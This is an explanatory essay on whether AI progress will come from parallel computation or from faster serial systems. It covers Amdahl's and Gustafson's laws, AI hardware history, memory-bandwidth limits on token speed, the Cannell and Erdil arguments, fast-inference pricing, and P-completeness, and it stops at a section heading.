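# Parallel computation or a single very capable system: the debate over the route to advanced AI

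## The disagreement and the computing terms it uses

The artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in wide use are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers that developers adjust by training on examples until the network turns inputs into useful outputs. These systems have become more capable as developers have put more computation into them. People who study AI disagree about where further ability will come from. Some expect it to come from parallel computation, meaning very many processors, or very many copies of a model, running at the same time. Others expect it to come from a single system that thinks faster or better than anything else. The answer affects how suddenly AI could advance and who would control the result.

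Much of the recent writing leans towards many systems working together rather than a single very capable one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concerns the step from artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed them. The paper describes the coordination of many AGI agents as one plausible route. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps. The paper compares groups of agents to human institutions. A research institute can handle problems too broad for any one scholar, and a fully automated company might do the same. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) sets out a "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, in which general ability emerges from a network of specialised agents with complementary skills. Much would then depend on practical matters, such as shared protocols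 for passing messages and the cost of replacing a human worker with an agent. If that cost stays high, the network stays sparse and general ability arrives later, if at all.

The case for systems of many agents still rests mostly on analogy. *Position* (2026) attacks the "dogma" that enlarging a single model will be enough, but it concedes that nobody has yet proved systems of agents better overall, and acknowledges that most research still centres on single models. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) goes further than the others and finds a "society of thought" debating inside every reasoning model. If that is right, the number of models is a poor measure of the number of minds, and part of the dispute is about what counts as one system.

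### Two questions that the debate merges

All four of those papers are about how many systems there will be. Other work is about whether the calculation runs as one fast chain of steps, each depending on the last, or as many chains at once. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) accept that much of the progress in machine learning came from doing more things at the same time, but argue that for some problems only a longer chain of steps will help. They use Sudoku as an example. Several people could share the work on an easy puzzle, because many blanks can be filled independently, but extra helpers on a hard one would mostly wait, because each blank depends on the others. A stack of easy puzzles may take the same total effort as a single hard one, but only the stack would get done faster with more people. The argument applies equally to one system or a thousand.

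Either answer to one question can go with either answer to the other. A large AI model is ordinarily counted as a single system, and it already runs on thousands of chips working in parallel. Brian, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site that often covers AI risk), quotes a projection from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4 model that training one model with a trillion adjustable numbers would occupy 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for about three months. There could also be many systems, each running a fast chain of steps, if several rival companies each operated one model on hardware built for speed.

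The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose long-running debate is the best-known version of the argument, differed mainly over the number of systems. Engineers who argue about chips are usually discussing how the calculation runs. It is easy to carry a conclusion from one argument into the other without noticing. The success of parallel hardware is weak evidence that many systems will shape the future, and a proof that some problems need long chains of steps would not show that one system must come to dominate.

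### The basic terms

*Compute* is the amount of calculation used or available, regardless of how many processors do it. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers, or in operations per second (FLOP/s).

*Serial speed* is how fast a chain of steps runs when each step needs the result of the one before. A baker has to mix a cake before baking it and bake it before icing it, so a second baker does little to speed up that cake. *Throughput* is the total work finished per second across everything running at once. For the bakery, it is the number of cakes finished in an hour. Adding ten ovens raises throughput but does not change serial speed.

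*Latency* is the delay before a single step or message is complete. It determines serial speed. If a calculation has 100 steps that each depend on the one before, and each step takes 20 milliseconds, the calculation takes two seconds, however much other work the machine does in the meantime.

The remaining terms are specific to AI models. *Weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained neural network. Like the bakery's recipe book, they are expensive to develop but cheap to copy. An *instance* is one running copy of a trained model, like one cook working from that book. When ten thousand people use the same chatbot at once, they are using ten thousand instances with identical weights. A *batch* is a group of inputs processed together so that each reading of the weights serves them all. If one person reads the recipe aloud while twelve cooks each follow it at their own bowl, one reading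 yields twelve cakes, although no single cake is ready any sooner. Batches help chips in the same way, because fetching the weights from memory takes time.

A single figure for compute doesn't distinguish how fast processors are from how many there are. One processor that performs a billion operations per second has the same FLOP/s as a thousand processors that perform a million each, but it is a thousand times faster on a chain of steps where each depends on the one before. Liu and colleagues complain that researchers who study enlarging AI models commonly report compute as one number and so treat speed and quantity as interchangeable.

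### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Computer engineers had a version of this argument decades before large language models existed. By the mid-1960s, advocates of parallel machines had been saying for over ten years that the single processor was near its limits and that progress would require connecting many computers. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, defended the single fast processor in a short paper.

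Amdahl's main evidence was a measurement showing that about 40% of the instructions computers executed in production work went on what he called data management housekeeping, which meant organising data rather than calculating with it. That share had barely changed in a decade. A machine dedicated to one purpose might halve it, but Amdahl thought it highly improbable that anyone could cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping seemed to be inherently sequential, so it limited how much parallel processing could speed up a job. If housekeeping were halved, a fifth of the work would still have to run in order, and the job could run at most five times faster. Cutting housekeeping to a third would raise that limit to about seven times. He added that real physical problems have irregular boundaries and uneven interiors, which make them hard to divide neatly among processors, and he estimated the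 resulting loss of performance at between half and one order of magnitude.

Amdahl also argued that parallel machines delivered less performance for the money. Statistics on the computers of the time showed performance rising with the square of cost, which engineers called Grosch's law, so twice the hardware in a single machine should deliver four times the performance. Two processors sharing a memory needed about 2.2 times the hardware of one, because of the switching between them, and Amdahl estimated that they would deliver only about 1.8 times the performance.

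The paper contains no equation. The formula that now carries Amdahl's name came from later readers. Take a job that needs one unit of time on one processor, let *p* be the share of that time that can be split up, and let *n* be the number of processors. The part that cannot be split still takes 1 − *p*. The rest shrinks to *p*/*n*. The speedup is the old time divided by the new:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

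Suppose 95% of a job can be split, so *p* = 0.95, and 1,000 processors are available. The time falls to 0.05 + 0.00095 = 0.05095 of the original, a speedup of 19.6. Adding more processors would bring the speedup closer to 1/0.05 = 20, but never above it. The first 100 processors give a speedup of 16.8, and the other 900 add less than 3.

For twenty years many engineers took this as a near-proof that large parallel machines were pointless. The best-known reply is Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). His team at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, had run three practical programs on a machine with 1,024 processors: a stress analysis of a beam, a simulation of surface waves and a simulation of unstable fluid flow. The serial share of these programs was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200. The team reported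 speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016.

The explanation was that Amdahl's formula holds the size of the job fixed as processors are added, and Gustafson observed that hardly anyone outside academic research works that way. Scientists with a bigger machine choose a finer grid or more time steps, and let the job grow until it fills the time they are willing to wait. Most of the added work can be divided among the processors, while serial work such as loading the program takes about as long as before. If *s′* is the share of time the *parallel* machine spends on serial work, a single processor would need *s′* + (1 − *s′*)*n* times as long to do the same enlarged job, so the scaled speedup is *n* + (1 − *n*)*s′*. For *n* = 1,000 and *s′* = 0.05, the speedup is about 950.

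| Processors | Fixed job, 5% serial (Amdahl) | Growing job, 5% serial (Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |

The Sandia result is consistent with Amdahl's law. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, a NASA report from May 1988, major newspapers ran stories within days of the team's winning an award and suggested that someone had disproved a basic law of computing. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Gustafson defined the serial percentage as a share of the running time on the parallel machine, whereas Amdahl's is a share of the running time on one processor, so the "5%" in the two columns of the table is not the same quantity. If a job takes one unit of time on 1,000 processors and spends 5% of it on serial work, it would take 950.05 units on one processor. The serial part would be 0.05 of those units,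 or about 0.005%. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 950.

Amdahl and Gustafson therefore disagree about what people want from a computer. Amdahl's limit applies when someone wants a given answer sooner, while Gustafson's much gentler line applies when they will accept a larger answer in the same time. Both cases occur in AI. A developer that acquires ten times as many chips tends to train a bigger model on more data over a similar number of months. A mathematician who wants one particular proof by Friday has a job of fixed size, and extra processors help only to the extent that the search can be divided among them. One problem with the figure of 950 is that it counts all the added work as gain. A grid a thousand times finer is rarely worth a thousand times as much to the scientist, and the same doubt applies to a thousand more instances of a model.

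### How AI hardware became parallel

Hillis, who wanted a computer for AI, refused to accept Amdahl's conclusion. His 1981 memo from the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The Connection Machine*, complained that programs grew slower as they grew smarter. AI programs used a few hundred facts and took minutes to make decisions that they needed to make in seconds. With a few million facts, they would have taken years. Faster serial machines could not close the gap, because a signal needs about a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) to cross even a six-inch cube, and a machine with steps that short would be less than a hundred times better than those already on sale. Hillis also thought the standard design was wasteful, because most of a computer's chip area was memory and the processor could reach only a few memory locations at a time. He proposed giving every small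 piece of memory its own simple processor and letting perhaps a million such cells exchange messages.

The idea had little support at first. In *Richard Feynman and the Connection Machine*, Hillis (1989) recalled describing a million-processor computer over lunch to the physicist Richard Feynman, who called it "positively the dopiest idea I ever heard" and then agreed to spend the summer working on it. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine*, the machine that Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, later built had up to 65,536 processors, each handling a single bit at a time. Competing machines from Cray, the market leader, had one or two very powerful processors.

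Decades later Hillis told Thiel (2016), in *Danny Hillis interview*, that he had discounted the supposed proofs against parallel computing because the brain works with a very large number of very slow components. The brain is a good example for tasks like recognising a face, which is how Hillis used it, but it does not establish that every kind of thinking can be divided as well. The machine's results did not prove him right at the time either. The Economist (2001) reported that its most successful use was scientific modelling, the same kind of work that Gustafson's team was doing. Thinking Machines also tried neural networks, and by Hillis's account got as far as telling a hammer from a pair of pliers. He said the methods for training such networks were already well understood, but the computers were thousands of times too slow. The company failed after a little over ten years.

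While Hillis was building, ordinary processors were getting faster so quickly that a rival design had little time to prove itself. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) estimates that single-processor performance grew about 100 times per decade until 2004. Heat then nearly stopped this growth. A chip's power consumption is proportional to its clock speed (the number of basic cycles it completes each second) multiplied by the square of its supply voltage. For years manufacturers had shrunk their circuits and lowered the voltage, which left room to raise the clock speed. Once they could lower the voltage no further, raising the clock speed made the chip hotter, and a mass-market device can remove at most a few hundred watts of heat per chip.

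The committee saw growth of only about two times per decade from 2004. Redesigning the inside of a single processor was also bringing diminishing returns, so twice the hardware no longer gave the fourfold performance Amdahl had described. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors (the tiny switches that do a chip's work) on each chip, and they used them to build additional processors. The committee found "no known alternative to parallel systems" for sustaining growth, and it worried that most programmers had no good way to use them.

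Neural networks turned out to be an exception to that worry. Most of their computation is multiplying large grids of numbers, and a machine can compute each entry of the result independently of the others. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips developed to draw video games and other graphics, are good at this kind of repetitive calculation. Hillis described them to Thiel as little Connection Machines.

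Opinion changed in 2012 after a result in an annual contest to label photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network with 60 million weights, trained on 1.2 million images for five to six days using two consumer graphics cards (GPUs). The network was too large for the memory of one card, so they put half of its artificial neurons on each and let the cards communicate only at certain layers. This made it an early example of one system whose calculation ran in parallel on separate chips. A variant entered in the contest left the correct label out of its five best guesses in 15.3% of cases, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. They wrote that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would improve the results without any new ideas.

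Language was harder to divide up because the leading networks for it were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a text in order and computes its internal state at each word from its state at the word before, so a passage of 1,000 words requires 1,000 steps in sequence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which avoids this sequence by relating every position in a text directly to every other. The number of sequential operations in a layer stays constant however long the text is. By the paper's formulas, a transformer layer does about twice as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer on a passage of 1,000 words at the standard model size, but it can do nearly all of it at once, which more than makes up for the extra arithmetic on a GPU. The larger model in the paper trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs and beat the best earlier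 English-to-German translation systems. Vaswani and colleagues gave ease of parallel training as one reason for the design, and transformers have since become the basis of most large language models.

A transformer still writes its output one symbol at a time, with each symbol depending on those before it. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out that parallel processing is therefore an advantage in training but not in generating text.

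Brian calls parallelization the most important mechanism in the improvement of AI. This describes the decade after 2012 well. Brian also predicted that the gains from parallelization would soon run out, and AI progress with them, but that prediction has been much less accurate.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives a reason for caution about concluding from this history that parallel methods are naturally better. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are the leading example of an idea that lost. Researchers had the main ideas by the 1980s, but for decades those ideas looked like failures on the machines they could buy. The change was abrupt once suitable chips arrived. Hooker compares a project that used 16,000 conventional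 processor cores with a later one that did the same job with four GPUs.

The argument also applies today, because chip designers now build for the methods that already dominate. Hooker expects this to make it ever more expensive to try anything else. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the point to the transformer. If chips are closely fitted to it, researchers may neglect approaches such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several rounds, even if those approaches would do better in the long run. Ideas that depend on long chains of fast steps have a similar handicap, since few machines exist that could test them well. The record since 2012 therefore shows what works on the kind of chips people had, and is weaker evidence about what intelligence requires. Critics who accuse AI-risk writers of neglecting hardware economics can draw on the same history.

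The word "lottery" does overstate the part played by luck. Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat, so some push towards parallel methods was coming whatever researchers preferred. The Connection Machine is also an awkward case, because it was built for AI but did not bring it about. Hooker attributes this to the machine suiting logic programming, in which a program draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, rather than neural networks. Hillis remembered neural networks as part of the machine's purpose and blamed a lack of scale. The 1981 memo is nearer to Hooker's version, since its stated aim is to handle knowledge stored in semantic networks, which are webs of linked facts. The two explanations may both be partly right, because the GPUs that eventually succeeded suited neural networks better and were also thousands of times faster.

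Liu and colleagues want hardware designers to put some of their effort instead into processors with high clock speeds and less movement of data. They point to Cerebras's CS-3, a processor that occupies a whole silicon wafer and keeps its memory on the chip, close to where it does the calculations.

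## The trade between one fast copy and many slower ones

Cerebras keeps the CS-3's memory close to its arithmetic units because a chip running a language model spends far more time fetching numbers from memory than calculating with them. This imbalance makes it cheap to run many copies of a model at ordinary speed and expensive to run one copy very fast.

### How a chip produces one token

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one, the chip turns the latest token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through the model's layers in order. At each layer, it fetches that layer's weights from memory and multiplies the list by them. Part of each layer, called attention, also uses the earlier text. To avoid reprocessing that text for each new token, the chip keeps a record of each earlier token in a *key-value cache*, which it also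 has to read from memory. The last layer produces a score for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer.

A model's weights are far too big for the small, fast memory beside a GPU's arithmetic units, so the chip has to fetch them again for every token (a word or part of one). Chen (2026) reports in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* that each of the 28 layers in Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, has about 470 megabytes of weights. The chip therefore moves about 13 gigabytes to produce one token, and it uses each weight for just one multiplication and one addition.

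*Memory bandwidth* is the number of bytes a chip can fetch per second. No token can be ready before the chip has fetched the weights it needs, which puts a floor under the time per token:

time per token ≥ bytes of weights / memory bandwidth

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research division, models a chip based on the company's Blackwell GPUs. The chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, fetches 4 terabytes per second and performs 2.25 quadrillion operations per second. A model with 70 billion weights, stored in one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. Reading the weights once per token takes 70/4,000 of a second, or 17.5 milliseconds, so one copy on this chip can't exceed 57 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token is about 140 billion operations, which take 0.06 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

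Real chips can take much longer per token than the floor. Chen calculated a floor of 3.93 milliseconds for the Qwen model on an H100, an Nvidia chip from the generation before Blackwell, but measured 14.83, or 67 tokens per second instead of 254. The H100 has 11 times the memory bandwidth of the L4, a cheaper Nvidia chip, but was only about four times as fast. Chen attributes the gap to the time the host computer takes to start each of the many small operations in a layer. Recording the sequence of operations once and replaying it made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster, which supports that explanation. The H100 still took 11.78 milliseconds, three times the floor.

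### What a batch changes

Once a chip has fetched a weight, it can use it for many texts before fetching the next one. If *W* is the size of the weights, *K* is the size of the cache for one text and *b* is the number of texts in the batch, the floor becomes:

time per step ≥ (*W* + *bK*) / memory bandwidth

Each step now produces *b* tokens, one for each text. For the 70-billion-weight model and texts of about 4,000 tokens, *K* is roughly 0.7 gigabytes. With a batch of 32, each step reads about 92 gigabytes, which takes 23 milliseconds. Each copy slows by nearly a quarter, from 57 tokens per second to 44, while total throughput rises about 25-fold, from 57 tokens per second to about 1,400.

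The gain from adding copies is limited by arithmetic and by the cache. At a few hundred copies, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, and further copies slow everything down. Each text also needs its own cache, so attention stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) points out that only the feed-forward part of a layer, which handles each token separately, does more arithmetic per byte as the batch grows. With long texts, the caches can outgrow the model. Davies and colleagues calculate that Llama-405B, an open model with 405 billion weights, needs 15.75 gigabytes of cache for one text of 64,000 tokens. A batch of 32 such texts needs 504 gigabytes, more than the weights take up.

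### One copy spread over many chips

A developer can also make one copy faster by dividing its weights among several chips. The chips read their shares at the same time, so their bandwidths add up. But they have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and they wait for one another each time.

Davies and colleagues estimate that a single copy of Llama-405B could write 86 tokens per second on 8 chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128, so 16 times as many chips would make it about nine times as fast. At 776 tokens per second, each token takes 1.29 milliseconds. The model has 126 layers, and the study assumes that each layer requires three exchanges between chips at 1.5 microseconds each, so about 0.57 milliseconds of that time is spent waiting. Adding chips would shorten the time spent reading data from memory but not this wait, which would limit one copy to about 1,760 tokens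 per second however many chips it used. This is the same pattern as Amdahl's law, with the exchanges between chips as the serial part.

The operator of those 128 chips can choose how many copies to run. In the table below, the highest and lowest speeds for each text length come from the study, and the middle speeds come from applying its formula to an intermediate batch size.

| Length of each text | Copies at once | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
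|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 1 | 776 | 776 |
| 4,000 tokens | 100 | about 680 | about 68,000 |
| 4,000 tokens | about 12,000 | 28 | 337,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 1 | 743 | 743 |
| 128,000 tokens | 12 | about 500 | about 6,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | about 380 | 42 | 16,000 |

With short texts, a single copy runs 28 times faster than a copy in the fullest batch, but the machine's total output falls by a factor of more than 400. Running a hundred copies at nearly the same speed reduces total output by only a factor of five. With long texts, twelve copies each run about 12 times faster than in a full batch, and total output falls by less than a factor of three. An operator with a moderate number of fast jobs to run together can therefore get most of the available speed with a fairly small loss of output.

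The study's figures are for an ideal machine, whose chips fetch data perfectly and whose software adds no delay. Chen's measurements show how far a real system can fall short of this.

### Cannell's move from speed to numbers

The same trade came up in the AI-risk debate through comparisons with the brain. In 2011 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the discussion site LessWrong, imagined an artificial brain made of memristors, electronic components that can store a value and calculate with it in the same place, much as synapses (the connections between brain cells) do. He estimated that a human-sized brain would need about 100 trillion memristors, costing around $200,000 if they became as cheap as flash memory. Because silicon switches billions of times per second, such a brain might think a million times faster than a human one and experience a year every 30 seconds.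 He recognised that moving data would be difficult, since the traffic between the brain's regions would also have to grow a million times.

Cannell did not expect this speed from GPUs, even then. He reasoned that a GPU separates memory from arithmetic and can access only about 100 of every billion bytes in one clock cycle, whereas the brain uses nearly all of its memory at once. GPU circuits covering the same area would run the artificial brain about a million times slower, at roughly human speed. His forecast of a million-fold speedup therefore depended on memristors, which he hoped to see on sale by 2013. He later acknowledged that memristors had been overhyped and the industry had built large clusters of GPUs instead.

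By 2015 he was writing about GPUs, and his emphasis had moved to the number of copies. He summed up the trade in a formula:

*B* × FLOP/s = *M* × *F* × *N*

*M* is the number of instances, *F* is how many times per second each one updates, and *N* is the number of connections in the network. *B* is the efficiency, the share of the chip's arithmetic that does useful work. Cannell's example was a GPU that performed a trillion operations per second and ran a network with a billion connections. It could run 100 copies at 10 updates per second, which uses all trillion operations (100 × 10 × 1 billion), so *B* is 1. A single copy might run five times faster, at 50 updates per second, but this uses only 50 billion operations per second. *B* falls to 0.05, and total throughput is 20 times lower.

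The formula describes the trade but doesn't explain it, because *B* depends on *M* and has to be worked out from the memory floor. A single copy of the 70-billion-weight model uses about 0.4% of the Blackwell-type chip's arithmetic capacity, so the penalty for running one copy alone is much larger than in Cannell's example. Despite the weakness of single copies, Cannell thought many instances of one model were almost as good as one faster instance, and better than a human organisation of the same size, because they share the same weights and all benefit from what any one learns.

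Cannell later argued more strongly that just holding a network the size of the brain would take about 1,000 GPUs. Those GPUs could run about 1,000 instances of it at human speed, but they could not run one instance 1,000 times faster. A million GPUs would give a million instances at human speed. He used this reasoning again in 2023 to argue against fast takeoff, the idea that an AI improving itself could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks.

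The estimates for Llama-405B suggest that Cannell was right about the thousand-fold speedup but too strict about smaller ones. Dividing the model among more chips than it needs makes a single copy faster, but delays between chips limit the speedup to about nine times. Cannell expected hardware that merges memory with arithmetic to win in the end, because it could run many different minds at perhaps 100 times human speed for the same price.

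### Erdil's argument about clock speed

A popular argument for very fast AI is that brain cells fire between 1 and 100 times per second while a GPU's clock ticks about a billion times, so an AI should think millions of times faster. Yudkowsky made a version of this argument in a 2011 debate with Hanson. Erdil (2024) replied in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that a clock tick doesn't correspond to any useful piece of thinking. On Nvidia's A100 chip, fetching a number from even the nearest cache memory takes about 30 ticks, and the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks.

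A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. Erdil assumed a model with 100 layers and two sequential multiplications per layer. Those 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token, which gives about 50 tokens per second. He noted that this isn't far above human reading speed. A chip can work on many texts during those 20 milliseconds, but the number depends on its FLOP/s and has little to do with its clock speed. Erdil concluded that people comparing AI with humans should look at throughput.

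He presented 50 tokens per second as a limit, but a copy can run faster than that. The 100 microseconds is the time for an *efficient* multiplication, so 50 tokens per second is the speed of a copy that uses the chip efficiently. Using the 4.5-microsecond figure instead gives 0.9 milliseconds per token, or about 1,100 tokens per second, but most of the chip's capacity is wasted at that speed.

Several readers objected that designers could build chips for speed. An engineer who worked on AI accelerators proposed giving every weight its own multiplier. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100, and the engineer thought it could run about a million times faster than the brain. Erdil answered that a brain-sized version with a quadrillion multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and at that size the speed of light would limit a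 shared clock to about 300,000 ticks per second. The engineer replied that the design would use thousands of separate chips with optical links, so it would not need a shared clock. Erdil pointed out that signals crossing the machine would still delay each token.

The engineer conceded that nobody was likely to build this machine, because slower hardware shared by many users earns more from the same silicon, and added that faster serial speed had no value for the models of the time. Another reader suggested the wafer-sized chips from Cerebras as a more practical option. These do a broadly similar amount of arithmetic for their area but have much lower latency.

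Readers also questioned whether 50 tokens per second was slow. One calculated that it amounts to 18,000 lines of code per hour, at least 100 times what a programmer normally writes. Erdil replied that quality matters too. Judged by speed alone, a pocket calculator thinks faster than GPT-4, and developers could always get more speed by accepting a worse model. This was a fair reply in 2024, but it becomes weaker as the output of fast models improves.

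### Hardware built for speed

Chip designers can lower the floor by raising memory bandwidth. The fastest option is SRAM, which sits on the same silicon as the arithmetic, but it takes up so much space that a chip can hold very little of it. The designs that Davies and colleagues compare show this trade between speed and capacity. The last column divides each memory's size by its bandwidth.

| Design | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Time to read all of it |
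|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-type GPU | 4 | 96 | 24 milliseconds |
| The same chip with newer memory (HBM4) | 18 | 192 | 11 milliseconds |
| Chip with SRAM only | 117 | 0.5 | 4 microseconds |
| Whole wafer with SRAM | 2,250 | 11 | 5 microseconds |

Many full batches run at about 42 tokens per second because, when weights and caches fill the memory, the chip has to read all of it at every step, which takes 24 milliseconds (first row). A machine with only SRAM is far quicker, but Llama-405B would need about 800 of the small chips or 37 wafers. Davies and colleagues find that the slower, larger memories deliver more tokens per dollar and per watt, while SRAM gives each user more speed. With very long texts, they expect faster memory to bring 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second. Reaching 10,000 would take smaller models, shorter texts or a way of producing several tokens at once. Speculative decoding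 partly achieves the last of these by having a small model draft a few tokens, which the large one checks in a single reading of its weights.

Companies now sell models at both fast and slower speeds. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that ran on Cerebras chips at more than 1,000 tokens per second. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, compared this with 68 tokens per second for the standard version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In August, OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, on the same hardware. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the model reached up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times its standard speed. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a post for Cerebras, put the model's speed at 11 times that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

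High speed is also possible without special chips. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reported that OpenAI was running its newer GPT-6 Astra on ordinary Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times the standard speed. OpenAI had used its own models to improve the software that runs on those chips.

Erdil's calculation therefore describes standard service well. If 750 tokens per second is 14 times the standard speed, the standard speed is about 54 tokens per second. Companies still run most copies at roughly the rate he calculated because large batches are economical, but they can run copies more than ten times faster for customers who pay for the speed.

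### What customers pay for speed

A faster service produces the same tokens from the same model, so customers pay extra only for speed. The speeds below are the maximum each company advertises.

| Service | Speed, compared with standard | Price per token, compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 Fast (February 2026) | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 Fast (November 2026) | 2.5 times | 2 times |
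| GPT-5.6 Sol Fast (November 2026) | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast (November 2026) | 8 times | 6 times |

The February figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* (2026), and the Fable 5.2 figures come from Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's *Fast mode* documentation gives the speed and price for GPT-5.6 Sol. In nine months, the price of the same relative speedup fell from six times the standard rate to twice the standard rate. The price of the very fastest service may be rising, however. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists Ultrafast for its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at three times the standard rate, increasing to six times in March 2027.

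OpenAI also charges less for work that can wait. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists batch processing at half the standard price. A million tokens of output from that model cost $25 in a batch, $50 at standard speed, $100 in Fast mode and $300 in Ultrafast, which makes Ultrafast 12 times as expensive as batch processing.

These prices are low compared with the cost of a person's time. If the standard service writes 50 tokens per second, a million tokens take about five and a half hours. Fast mode would save a little over three hours for an extra $50, or about $15 per hour saved. Ultrafast would save nearly five hours for an extra $250, or about $50 per hour. These estimates leave out the charge for input, which can be large when a model reads a lot of text, but they help explain why a company might pay for speed when a skilled employee is waiting for the answer.

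These prices are also much lower than Cannell's example would suggest. In that example, a fivefold speedup cut throughput by a factor of 20, whereas OpenAI sells an eightfold speedup for six times the price. Prices include profit and may be subsidized, so they don't show the cost directly. Still, the Llama-405B estimates suggest a plausible reason for the difference. A company with enough customers for its fast service can group their requests in small batches, so it never has to run a copy for only one customer.

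The premium is good evidence that some customers want serial speed, and the engineer's 2024 remark that it had no value is out of date. OpenAI's capacity plans are a further sign of demand. The company first offered Ultrafast only to selected customers and promised more access as capacity grew. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed in January to add 750 megawatts of low-latency capacity from Cerebras in stages up to 2028. Price lists do not show how many tokens customers buy at each speed, though, so the size of this demand is unclear.

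The advertised uses suggest that that demand comes from tasks where a late answer is worth much less. OpenAI suggests Ultrafast for diagnosing a failed computer system, talking to customers by voice and helping shoppers before they give up on a purchase. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, describes the same effect in older technology. An airbag controller has to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash, and a slower one is useless however good its decision. He also expected competition to push buyers towards speed, especially in markets such as finance where the first to react can take most of the gain.

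Anthropic advised customers in February to use the standard mode for longer autonomous runs, and OpenAI advises against sending large batch jobs through Fast mode. Faster token generation helps less when a model spends much of its time reading the input or waiting for outside tools, both of which Diario TI counts as part of the total delay. By Amdahl's formula, if an agent spends half its time waiting for tools, writing eight times faster speeds up the whole job by only 1.8 times.

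Research is the use that matters most for the debate over advanced AI. OpenAI reports that its researchers commonly start a set of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and that Ultrafast lets them run several rounds in a working day. This would be a gain in serial speed, because each round depends on the results of the last. But OpenAI was promoting its own product and gave no figure for how much sooner any research was finished.

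## Problems that cannot be split among processors

Some calculations, like those rounds of experiments, must be done in order because each step needs the result of the step before it. The *serial depth* of a computation is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, and it sets a minimum running time no matter how many processors are available.

A different method can sometimes reduce the depth. *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC* (Limaye and Husfeldt, 2026) uses the example of multiplying a long list of numbers. Multiplying 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 steps. With 512 processors, each could multiply one pair at the same time, and the results could then be paired and multiplied in the same way until one number is left, which takes 10 rounds. Both methods perform 1,023 multiplications. The theoretical case for serial speed is that some problems probably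 have no such rearrangement.

### P, NC and P-complete problems

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. *P* is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. *NC* ("Nick's Class", after the computer scientist Nick Pippenger) contains the problems in P that can be split among a polynomial number of processors so that the solving time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so an input of a million items might take 400 rounds (20 squared) instead of a million.

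Most researchers believe that P also contains problems outside NC. The best candidates are the *P-complete* problems. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for any P-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates for a given set of inputs. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order, and nobody knows a general way to skip most of the steps.

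### An example worked by hand

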